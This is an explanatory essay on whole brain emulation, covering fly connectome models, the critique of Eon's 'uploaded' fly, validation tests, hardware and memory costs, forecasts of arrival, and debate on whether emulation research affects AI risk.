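They trained 50 versions of the model and compared the versions' predictions with results from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to dimming light. The versions' median prediction was right for all 32, and the version that did best at the task was right for 30. The versions also correctly predicted that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, detect motion, with T4 responding to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones.

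The researchers then tested what each ingredient contributed. Models with the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still predicted the preferences for brightening or darkening well, but predicted poorly which neurons detect motion. Models built only from the connections between cell types, without the wiring of individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly.

A model could do well at detecting motion with the wrong mechanism, so anyone judging the 50 versions by performance alone could easily have picked a wrong one. The versions fell into three groups according to how one type of T4 neuron responded to motion. In the first group it responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In the second it responded to downward motion, and in the third it had no preferred direction. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the error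 with the neuron's preference reversed was less than half a percent higher than with the correct preference.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Two days later, the company explained how the fly worked in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

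Eon built its virtual fly mainly from existing parts. The brain is the model by Philip Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, and colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints based on X-ray scans of a real fly. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software reads the activity of a few output neurons. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. Eon says updating every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

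The company chose the output neurons by hand, based on what researchers already knew about them. One sets the fly's forward speed, two steer, a few trigger cleaning, and MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. The virtual fly's commands go to controllers already trained to imitate fly movements, which compute how to move the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do much of this computation.

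The video also shows activity from the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues. Eon calls this activity "decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does.

Eon acknowledges most of these limits. Andregg noted that the company could not trace the real motor neurons, because the connectome did not include the body, and that the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories. In its technical post, Eon adds that hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, and that it chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. In the same post, Eon warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

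Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the brain model: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward. The video would look much the same, because the controllers can already produce the movements for each action. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, adds that the controllers can hide the brain model's mistakes by turning a noisy or badly timed command into a normal step.

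The brain model probably does contribute to feeding. MN9 triggers feeding in Eon's fly, and Shiu and colleagues had shown that sugar almost never activates MN9 when the connection strengths are shuffled. A virtual fly with shuffled connection strengths would therefore probably walk normally but fail to eat. Eon's post does not report this experiment, which would be a useful test of the whole system.

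The male fly map published in 2026 could remove one of the obstacles because it includes the nerve cord, which Eon names as a useful addition. A model based on this map could follow a command from the brain to the motor neurons. Researchers would still have to work out how the motor neurons' activity moves the muscles and how signals from the legs change the next command.

### Where the 91% came from

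Andregg did not explain how he got the 91% accuracy figure, but it matches one in the 2024 paper by Shiu and colleagues. They had tested 164 of their brain model's predictions, and 91% agreed with experiments. The predictions included whether a particular neuron responds to sugar, whether activating it extends the proboscis, and whether silencing it makes the fly less likely to feed. The brain model had no body at the time, so the figure cannot measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

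The mix of predictions also inflates the figure. Most of them came from the test of 106 cell types, where the right answer was usually "no". The paper gives an accuracy of 84% for the remaining predictions.

Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reproduces another version of the company's announcement, which says the earlier brain model predicted "motor behavior at 95% accuracy". That figure is probably the result for the 106 cell types alone. Both figures are good evidence that the wiring helps predict what particular neurons do, but neither comes from comparing the virtual fly's movements or choices with those of real flies.

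### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues released a preprint about a "digital sphinx", a virtual fly controlled by a worm's connectome. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, signals from the fly's body enter the worm network through random connections, and an artificial neural network called a decoder turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The team trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, letting it try out movements and rewarding the better ones. The fly walked realistically even though worms have no legs.

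A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose one neuron's activity rises and falls as sin(ωt) and another's as cos(ωt), where ω sets the pace of the steps. Each leg has to swing at the same pace but with its own timing, φ. Since

sin(ωt + φ) = cos(φ) sin(ωt) + sin(φ) cos(ωt),

a decoder can produce the right rhythm for any leg by adding the two signals in the right proportions. Two neurons could therefore set the timing of all six legs, whatever those neurons do in the animal they came from. With 300 neurons and a decoder that can learn more complicated combinations, there is far more to work with.

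Brunton's team trained the sphinx's decoder to use the worm's activity, whereas Eon chose its fly's output neurons by hand and passed their signals to controllers that could already walk. So the sphinx does not show that a worm connectome would work in Eon's system. But in both cases the ability to walk comes from a trained component outside the connectome. Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual-system model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly accepted the criticism, saying "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

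Other models move realistically without any connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies under the control of a network trained on recordings of real flies. OIST's *A leap in behavioral modelling* describes a mathematical model that generates a worm's changing body shapes and closely matches real worms in speed and in how often they change behaviour. OpenWorm's design document *DD002* sets its main criterion for success as a match within 15% on measures such as crawling speed and wavelength. A good enough model of body shapes might meet that criterion without representing any neurons.

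Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a model is an emulation, because models that are not emulations so often produce it too. Suppose 95% of emulations and 90% of other models with trained controllers would walk realistically. Seeing a model walk realistically should then multiply the odds that it is an emulation by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If 80% of emulations but only 10% of the other models would pass some other test, passing it should multiply the odds by eight.

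### Better tests

One better test is to predict neural activity that the researchers did not use to build the model. Lappalainen and colleagues did this. Anyone with a wiring map and recordings from the same animal could do it too, and the zebrafish project at Janelia is producing both. Carboncopies suggests checking a fly's internal compass, a circuit whose activity tracks the direction the animal is facing. When the virtual fly turns, activity in the model's compass should shift as it does in a real fly. A trained walking controller would not produce this pattern in the brain model.

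Matching recorded activity isn't enough by itself, though, because a simulation can do this if the new recordings resemble the ones it learned from. Zanichelli and colleagues describe artificial networks that Simeon and colleagues trained on recordings from 284 worms. The networks contained no wiring map, but given a stretch of past activity, they could predict up to about the next 20 seconds of activity.

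Researchers can make the test harder by disturbing the brain. The atlas by Randi and colleagues can serve as a benchmark because it records what happens when nearly every neuron in a worm's head is stimulated individually. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, researchers stimulated each neuron in their model of the worm's movement circuit and compared the responses with the atlas's measurements. These comparisons should also include simple baselines, such as a model with shuffled wiring or one that always predicts no response. Without the no-response baseline, a score of 95% in the fly experiment looks much better than it is.

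A learning test would check a model's rules for how the brain changes, as well as its copy of the brain's present state. Researchers could repeatedly pair a smell with food for both a living worm and its model, then compare how quickly each came to prefer the smell and how long the preference lasted. Shiu's and Eon's fly models could not pass a similar test, because nothing in them changes with experience. A pass would be more convincing if the researchers had set the learning rules beforehand from other experiments, since otherwise they could adjust the rules until the two learning curves matched.

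The most demanding test is whether a model reproduces something particular to one animal. Researchers could toss a coin for each of ten flies and, if it landed heads, train that fly to avoid a smell that flies normally approach. A second team, not told which flies were trained, would scan all ten brains and build a model of each. The chance that all ten models would approach or avoid the smell as their own flies did by luck alone would be 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024.

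This test could not be run on any of the models described here. The visual-system model, for example, repeats one standard circuit across the whole eye, so it contains nothing specific to an individual fly. The test would require separate maps of several trained animals, and models detailed enough to preserve the differences training made. It would also bear directly on whether a static picture of a brain contains enough information to recover a memory, the question that divided the neuroscientists in the 2024 survey.

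## Running an emulation and making it more than human

A computer runs a brain model by moving it forward in small steps of time. The simplest programs update every neuron and synapse at every step, so the computing load is

operations per second = (N_n × c_n + N_s × c_s) / Δt

N_n and N_s are the numbers of neurons and synapses, c_n and c_s are the numbers of arithmetic operations it takes to update one neuron and one synapse, and Δt is the length of a time step in seconds.

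Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computational load for two reference models. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments, models the ion channels in each with Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and models short-term changes in synapses with the Tsodyks–Markram model. Neither includes long-term plasticity, so neither could form lasting memories.

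In the detailed model, a step lasts 0.1 milliseconds, and an update takes about 345 operations for a neuron and 8 for a synapse. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, running the model in real time takes

(86 × 10^9 × 345 + 170 × 10^12 × 8) / 0.0001 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second.

Synapses account for 98% of this total, so uncertainty about the number of neurons hardly affects it. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 to 1,000 trillion, which puts the total between 8 × 10^18 and 8 × 10^19.

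A program can avoid most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Suppose neurons fire once a second on average, and each spike takes 100 operations per synapse because the program has to calculate how far the synapse has recovered since the previous spike. The synapses then need 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second, 800 times fewer than before. The neurons still need 3 × 10^17 because their voltages change continuously. The total therefore falls only about 44-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a reduction of several orders of magnitude even for the detailed model, which looks too high given these figures.

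### Estimates from 10^15 to 10^43

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing load for most of their levels of detail. The last column below shows how long El Capitan, a supercomputer that performs 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second, would take at full speed to simulate one second of brain activity.

| Level | Operations per second | Memory (petabytes) | El Capitan's time for one second |
|---|---|---|---|
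| 3. Analog network population | 10^15 | 0.05 | 0.6 milliseconds |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 8 | 0.6 seconds |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 10 | 1.6 hours |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^25 | 1,000 | 2 months |
| 7. Proteome | 10^26 | 10,000 | 2 years |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 100,000 | 18 years |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^30 | 1 million | 18,000 years |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^43 | 300 billion | 10^17 years |

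The figure for level 4 is probably ten times too low. It is based on 10^15 synapses, each updated 1,000 times a second with 10 operations per update, which comes to 10^19 operations a second.

The 2025 report's detailed model belongs to level 5 but needs about 700 times less computation than the roadmap's estimate for that level, mainly because it uses five compartments per neuron where Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about 10,000, or 10^15 in total. The computing budget therefore depends more on whether five compartments are enough to capture what dendrites do than on most improvements in hardware.

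The roadmap also predicted when each level would become affordable. Its optimistic forecast, based on trends in supercomputers, was that 10^18 operations per second would cost $1 billion by about 2008 and $1 million by 2019. Its cautious forecast, based on ordinary computers, put those dates at about 2023 and 2042. The cautious forecast was much closer, since El Capitan reached this speed in 2024 and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a supercomputer at $600 million.

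Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gave a far lower estimate. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software, and found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. He put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 at under 10%.

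A common way to make such estimates is to count the spikes that arrive at synapses. If 170 trillion synapses each receive one spike a second and each spike takes six operations, the total is about 10^15 operations a second. The detailed model's total is about 14,000 times higher, mostly because it updates each synapse 10,000 times a second instead of once per spike.

Another method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit on its computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, a limit known as Landauer's principle. A brain that runs on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, but it makes very high estimates such as 10^43 hard to believe as measures of the brain's computation.

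Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match human abilities, so his estimate does not cover what an emulation would need. His example tasks include writing code to solve a complex software problem and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature*. A program could do all of them as well as a person without having any particular person's memories or motives, and he set aside personal identity and consciousness. He also assumed that the computer had enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its processors busy, which is the hardest condition for a brain model to meet.

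### Why memory runs out first

If each synapse takes 16 bytes to record its strength, target and current state, 170 trillion synapses take 2.7 petabytes, or about 3 petabytes with some working space. The computer has to keep all of it in fast memory, because a spike could require reading any part of it at any moment.

The H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 37,500 of them to hold 3 petabytes. Each chip can read about 3 terabytes a second and perform about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second. The table shows how many chips the synapses would require for memory, reading speed and operations.

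| Requirement | Update every synapse at every step | Update synapses only when spikes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Performing the arithmetic | 200,000 chips | 250 chips |
| Reading the memory | 9 million chips | 900 chips |
| Holding the memory | 37,500 chips | 37,500 chips |

In the first method, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. The second method avoids that wait but still needs 37,500 chips to store the synapses, even though 250 could do their arithmetic. In either case, the neurons' arithmetic would take the capacity of about 4,500 more chips.

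A chip's advertised speed can overstate how fast it would run a brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a cluster like xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, could run the detailed model. But most of that peak comes from circuits built to multiply dense tables of numbers, which are poorly suited to a brain's sparse, irregular wiring. The chips' ordinary circuits reach 6.7 × 10^18 operations per second. If they updated every synapse at every step, the emulation would run at half of real-time speed at best, and waiting for memory would make it far slower.

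A fleet of 10,000 H100s would hold only 0.8 petabytes, so it could run the model only if programmers compressed the synapse data almost fourfold. This may be possible for simpler synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom list theoretical estimates of about 1 to 5 bits of stored information per synapse, compared with the 128 bits assumed here, although a program also needs some bits to record where each synapse leads. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so about 10,400 of them could hold the full 3 petabytes. Adding long-term plasticity would increase the number of chips needed, because the program would have to track each synapse's recent history.

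Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, that makes processing about 240 times faster, memory 10 times and connections 5 times. The gap is likely to grow unless engineers design hardware for emulation. Intel's Hala Point, a machine whose circuits imitate spiking neurons, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take 75 of these machines by neuron count, but more than 1,300 by synapse count.

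### The largest simulations so far

Several teams have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, or nearly as many. In 2021, Yamazaki and colleagues modelled a human-sized cerebellum on Japan's K computer. In 2024, Lu and colleagues ran a whole-brain model on 14,012 graphics chips. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) described a larger one on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

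| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamazaki, 2021 (cerebellum only) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 times slower than real time |
| Lu, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 times slower |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not reported |

CerebroSim's main runs took about 2,900 seconds of computing, but Feng and colleagues do not report how much brain activity this covered, so how much slower than real time it ran is unknown. It performed 24.44 × 10^15 operations per second on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes (its separate computers). Those nodes have a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second, so it used about 1% of their arithmetic capacity. The model would not fit on fewer than 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory.

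Part of the problem is that spikes travel between nodes as many tiny messages. The average message in CerebroSim carried 357 bytes, while network links reach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. The team therefore bundled messages heading in the same direction. They also made use of the time real spikes take to travel along an axon. This delay averaged about 76 steps in their model, so the computer could send most spikes well before they were due and keep calculating in the meantime. Together, these changes made the whole program 59 to 262% faster than it was with standard communication software.

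CerebroSim's most effective way of saving memory would not work for an emulation. The program can discard its synapses and recreate them from a formula whenever they are needed to transmit a spike, which cut memory use to 22% of the original in a test on part of the brain. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich used a similar method when he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store his model's synapses. The method works because the connections are drawn at random from a statistical distribution, so the same formula always produces the same ones. A person's synapses reflect their life, and no short formula could reproduce them. Synapses that change with learning would also have to be stored, whereas CerebroSim's never change.

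None of these models is an emulation of anyone. Lu and colleagues estimated the connections between small blocks of brain from scans of living people, then adjusted the model until its output resembled recordings of blood flow. Its correlation with the recordings was 0.75 across the cortex. But each block was a 3-millimetre cube containing a huge number of neurons, so the match is only weak evidence about any single connection. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought the biological evidence was too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain.

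The detailed neuron models that an emulation might require have run only at a smaller scale. Feng and colleagues cite a November 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex that ran 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Each node handled about 180,000 synapses, compared with 65 million per node in Yamazaki's simpler model of the cerebellum. The whole simulation had 1/6,500 as many synapses as a human brain.

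### How fast an emulation could think

Running one emulation on 37,500 H100s would cost $75,000 an hour, or about $660 million a year, if each chip rents for $2 an hour. This covers only the chips. The program would first have to fit the model's parameters to data, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate what that would cost. A virtual environment would add very little, since Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that convincing sights, sounds and other sensations need only several hundred trillion operations per second.

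An emulation running on 37,500 chips could think at most about eight times as fast as a person. Each step simulates 0.1 milliseconds (100 microseconds) of brain activity. Each chip has to update 2.3 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, which takes at least 12 microseconds per step. In practice the emulation would be slower, because the chips also have to exchange spikes. At eight times human speed, an hour of the emulation's own time would cost about $9,400.

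More chips would shorten the calculation but not the time messages take to travel. At 100 times human speed, the computer would have one microsecond per step, but a message on LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds per hop. Programmers could get around this for connections with long delays by sending spikes early. They could also put neurons with short connections on the same chip. If a simpler model of the neuron turned out to be accurate enough, they could use longer steps, and steps of one millisecond would allow ten times the speed.

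These limits matter because speed is one of the main ways an emulation might become superintelligent. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that thinks like a person's but much faster, and imagines an emulation at 10,000 times human speed writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If each step simulated 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, the machine would have 10 nanoseconds to compute it. Light travels only three metres in that time, so the whole machine would have to be smaller than a room and contain no ordinary network. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a society of emulations, assumes a typical speed of about 1,000 times human. That allows 100 nanoseconds per step, a tenth of the time LineShine needs for one hop.

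Even a tenfold speed-up would be valuable for work done entirely in the mind, such as mathematics, since a year of thought would take about five weeks. It would help less with work that depends on the outside world, since an emulated chemist, for example, would still have to wait just as long for reactions to finish.

### Many copies of one person

Copying is the advantage Hanson emphasises most. If one emulation learned a skill, every later copy of it would have that skill, and the copies could work together as what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. A large data centre could quickly transfer the 3 petabytes needed to make a copy, but running it would be expensive. A hundred copies would need 3.75 million H100s and cost $7.5 million an hour, and a million copies would need 37.5 billion H100s.

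Copies of one person might share some of this hardware. They would start with the same synapses, so the computer could store one set and keep a separate record of each copy's activity. As the copies learned different things, it would need to store more, but perhaps only the synapses that had changed. Sharing would save the most memory with short-lived copies, which work on one task and then stop, because fewer of their synapses would have changed. Nobody has tried this with a brain model, and the amount of memory saved depends on how many synapses change in a day of ordinary learning.

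The benefit of more copies also shrinks when parts of a task have to be done in order. If a fraction s of the work must be done in sequence and n copies divide the rest, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If a tenth of a project has to be done in sequence, 100 copies finish it about nine times as fast as one, and no number of copies could finish it ten times as fast. Copies of one person would also share blind spots, so having them check each other's work would catch careless mistakes but not the ones that person would always make. Copying several people with different expertise would help with this but would require more scans.

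These conclusions are most sensitive to the memory needed per emulation. If 10^15 operations per second were enough, 15 H100s could do the arithmetic, but their combined 1.2 terabytes of memory would be 2,500 times too small to store the synapses. Large populations of emulations would therefore require much cheaper memory, or a far more compact description of a person that still preserved what mattered.

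### Changing the emulated brain

Builders could also try to make an emulation think better, not just run it faster or make more copies. Bostrom calls a mind that thinks better than a human one a "quality superintelligence". Builders could add neurons to the cortex, make synapses learn more quickly, or adjust neuromodulators to improve attention. Hardware is a smaller obstacle here, since doubling the synapses would only double the number of chips, to 75,000.

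Nobody knows which changes would make an emulated brain more capable than a human one. Improving a brain would require at least some understanding of how it produces intelligence, even though copying one may not. Someone adding neurons, for example, would have to decide how to connect them, and a complete wiring map would show only the existing connections.

Researchers could partly make up for this by trial and error. They could save an emulation, change one parameter, let it run, and return to the saved version if the change did harm. At eight times human speed, a month of an emulation's life would take about 91 hours and cost $6.8 million, so even a well-funded project could afford only a limited number of long trials. If emulations are conscious, they would also experience the effects of each failed trial.

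A change that raises ability could also alter personality or motivation, because the brain uses many of the same chemicals for both. For example, drugs that imitate dopamine improve movement in people with Parkinson's disease, but they lead some patients to gamble compulsively, including people who had never been interested in gambling.

Suppose a person values an evening with friends at 5 and an evening of mathematics at 4. A change that makes solving problems 30% more rewarding would raise the value of mathematics to 5.2. The person would then choose mathematics every evening and become better at it, so the change would look like a success if judged by a test of mathematical ability.

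Unlike doctors, researchers could compare the altered emulation with an unaltered copy of the same person. The two would diverge even without the change, since small differences grow over time, so researchers would need several copies of each to separate the effect of the change from chance. They would also have to know which differences to look for. Standard tests could reveal a change in mathematical ability, but a change in loyalty to friends may show only in situations that arise every few years.

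## Whether emulation could arrive in time to matter

Nobody can speed up, copy or improve an emulation until one exists, and forecasts put the first human emulation decades away. Meanwhile, AI trained on data already does some of the work that people once expected emulations to do.

### A forecast from 2014

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. An emulation arrives in the year when the last of three requirements is met:

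T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

T_hardware is the year when a project can afford enough computing power. Sandberg drew a level of detail, usually close to detailed electrophysiology (level 5 in the 2008 roadmap), and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. He compared these with curves of future computing power that were fitted to past data and eventually level off. He assumed that serious work on scanning starts at a random point in the 30 years after 2014 and typically takes about a decade. The neuroscience needed to interpret the scan starts at the same time, but its duration is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

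Emulation is unlikely to arrive early because all three requirements must be met first. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by a given year, the chance that all three were ready would be 12.5%.

Among the futures in which emulation arrived, the median arrival date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% were before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all futures, computers never became powerful enough. If those count as failures, the date by which emulation has a 50% chance of arriving falls between 2064 and 2080.

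The predicted arrival date is very sensitive to the curve used to project hardware progress. When Sandberg fitted a plain exponential, which followed the slower long-term trend, the median date moved to 2115. He described the model as mostly a way of combining his own guesses.

### What has changed since 2014

Sandberg left memory out of the model because he expected enough memory to be available many years before enough processing power. The estimates in the previous section suggest instead that memory is the tighter limit.

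Scanning has improved a great deal. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, now sees a path to a map in about five years for $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. The essay later puts the cost of a first map in the low hundreds of millions, still a small fraction of the 2023 estimate.

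Recording from living brains has improved much less. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), expects that recording every neuron in a mouse may not be possible until late this century, if ever. Emulating a large brain would therefore require predicting what neurons do from their structure and molecules, which nobody has shown to work across a whole brain.

If it does work, Schons thinks an accurate model of a fly-sized brain could take three to eight years and cost about $100 million. A mouse brain model could follow in the mid-2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. These dates assume generous funding and no major setbacks. A more conservative estimate adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, and Schons says costs could easily be ten times higher.

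The human date comes from extrapolating costs. A human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so costs would have to fall about a thousandfold, which takes about ten halvings. That would take 20 years at two years per halving, but could take less than a decade if costs fell as fast as those of DNA sequencing.

| Forecast | What would have to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
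| Sandberg, hardware levels off | A human emulation, if one ever arrives | 50% by 2064 |
| Sandberg, exponential hardware | A human emulation | 50% by 2115 |
| Schons, optimistic | A generic human brain model | Late 2040s |
| Schons, conservative | A generic human brain model | Late 2060s to late 2090s |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey | A human emulation that behaves indistinguishably from the original | 50% by about 2125 |

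The estimates differ partly because they are for different targets. Schons expects the first models to combine data from many brains, so they would not preserve any one person's memories or personality. The surveyed neuroscientists were considering a much harder target.

### AI that does not copy a brain

In a 1994 essay, Hanson supposed that AI might be so hard to design that uploads would come first. That now looks very unlikely. By late 2026, AI systems trained on data had proved major open conjectures and were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories.

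Emulation's main attraction was that its builders would not need a theory of intelligence, but the developers of today's AI systems don't have one either. They choose an architecture and a training signal, and training determines the rest. An emulation would therefore need some other advantage, such as being a particular person or having human motives.

### Building an emulation with AI's help

djbinder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, expects general AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. On that view, the more useful question is how quickly a very capable AI could finish the work on emulation. It could take over the proofreading and design better experiments, but the laboratory work would still take time.

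| Step | Estimated time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons respond and learn | 3–12 months | Cultured neurons take 1–3 months to mature |
| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 months | Any mistake means repeating the test |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes weeks |

These steps add up to 7 to 20 months, and they mostly have to happen in order. Researchers cannot test a mouse emulation properly until they know the rules its neurons follow. They would also want that test to succeed before destroying a human brain, because they could not label a missed molecule afterward. djbinder estimates a minimum of about six months and considers more than a year realistic.

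Even 20 months could be too short to check a copy meant to preserve someone's long-run motivations. An emulated mouse might run faster than real time, but checking that it still matches a living mouse after a year of learning takes a year, because the living mouse can't be sped up.

An emulation would also be expensive to run. djbinder assumes it would need 20,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour each and would run at one to five times human speed. An hour of its thought would then cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as a senior professional who charges $200 an hour. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, 41 forecasters gave a central estimate of about $5,300 for an hour of the first emulation's experience, with a range from $90 to $236,000.

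The cost comparison with AI is far worse for emulation. At the prices djbinder uses, an AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for 3 to 9 cents. An emulation that took three hours at human speed would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

A network that needs less compute, trained to imitate the emulation, might narrow the gap. djbinder thinks such a network could imitate the next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident that it could imitate how a person's beliefs change over months. Training it to do that might require running the emulation through years of experience, which would be slow and could harm whoever was living through it.

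Many of these numbers are rough estimates that djbinder made with help from Claude. Claude wrote the appendices, which contain the calculations for the scan's staff and equipment, the cost of measuring how neurons learn, and the number of chips per emulation. The chip estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 is consistent with the 37,500 calculated in the previous section. The times in the table are harder to check because nobody has completed any of the three steps. But even a hundredfold error in the cost figures would leave AI more than 10,000 times cheaper for the memo.

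### If other AI development stopped

djbinder allows one important exception: a lasting worldwide halt to other AI development. Emulations would then not have to compete with ever better AI, and copies of trusted people might help make the next steps safer.

djbinder estimates how much it would help to spend money on emulation now, in case such a halt happens. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months to build, and early spending makes it arrive Δ months sooner. The spending matters only if the halt would have collapsed during those Δ months. The chance of that is about

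hΔ e^(−hT),

which is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, the estimated effect of spending $100 million, this is 0.9%. Since h is unlikely to have exactly the best value, djbinder uses 0.3%. Multiplying by a 1% chance that emulations are useful and the halt happens, and by a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time, gives a benefit of three in a million.

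The 12-month figure assumes that general AI already exists and can help. If governments stopped AI development before then, emulation could take decades. A halt would need to last about 17 months on average to have a 50% chance of outlasting a 12-month project, and 36 years on average to have the same chance with a 25-year project. Early spending might achieve more in this case, though, because djbinder's low estimate of its effect assumes that a later AI would quickly redo most of the work.

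### Partial emulations

A more serious objection is that emulation research could make other AI more dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 LessWrong post apparently by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, despite large risks. It warns about what researchers would produce on the way to one.

Some parts and processes of the brain are much easier to copy than others, so researchers would almost certainly learn to emulate some of them long before they could emulate a whole person. A partial emulation might be a patch of cortex or an accurate long-term model of one neuron. AI developers could enlarge it, train it and build it into their own systems. The author therefore thinks that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm, and that only near-complete success would do good.

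A person's abilities may also be easier to copy than their kindness. When researchers cannot measure some feature of the brain, they can train a substitute until the model performs well, but good performance is much easier to test for than human motivation. The resulting emulation might act like a person for half a minute, then less and less like one as its artificial learning rules took effect.

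The trained models of the fly visual system built by Lappalainen and colleagues show this problem on a small scale. Some had a neuron tuned to the wrong direction, yet they detected motion almost as well as the correct ones. A test of ability might also miss a similar error in a trained substitute for part of a human motivational system.

Leaving out learning would make a partial emulation less dangerous but also much less useful. According to the post, a human copy that stays accurate for one minute would probably be about as useful as a present-day language model. In the discussion below the post, its author doubts that many copies lasting 30 minutes each could solve hard problems by passing work to one another, but finds this somewhat plausible at five to ten hours and thinks a month would probably be enough. A copy that could work for a month would need realistic learning, which is also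 what AI developers would most want to take.

One commenter replied that AI companies are already improving their systems quickly, so a few ideas from neuroscience would hardly matter. The author answered that this argument undermines the reason for building emulations. If an emulated person could do something decisive that existing AI could not, the project would have put a powerful new ability into a computer, where others might copy it.

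This is especially a problem for the idea of pursuing emulation during a halt. Emulations would face the least competition then, but that is also when a leaked learning algorithm could do the most to restart the race.

### Maps and low-fidelity copies

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued for mapping brains in a 2023 post, *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. In a reply to the 2026 post, a commenter who is evidently Byrnes agrees that a project to build true human emulations would probably be harmful, but defends connectomics as an exception.

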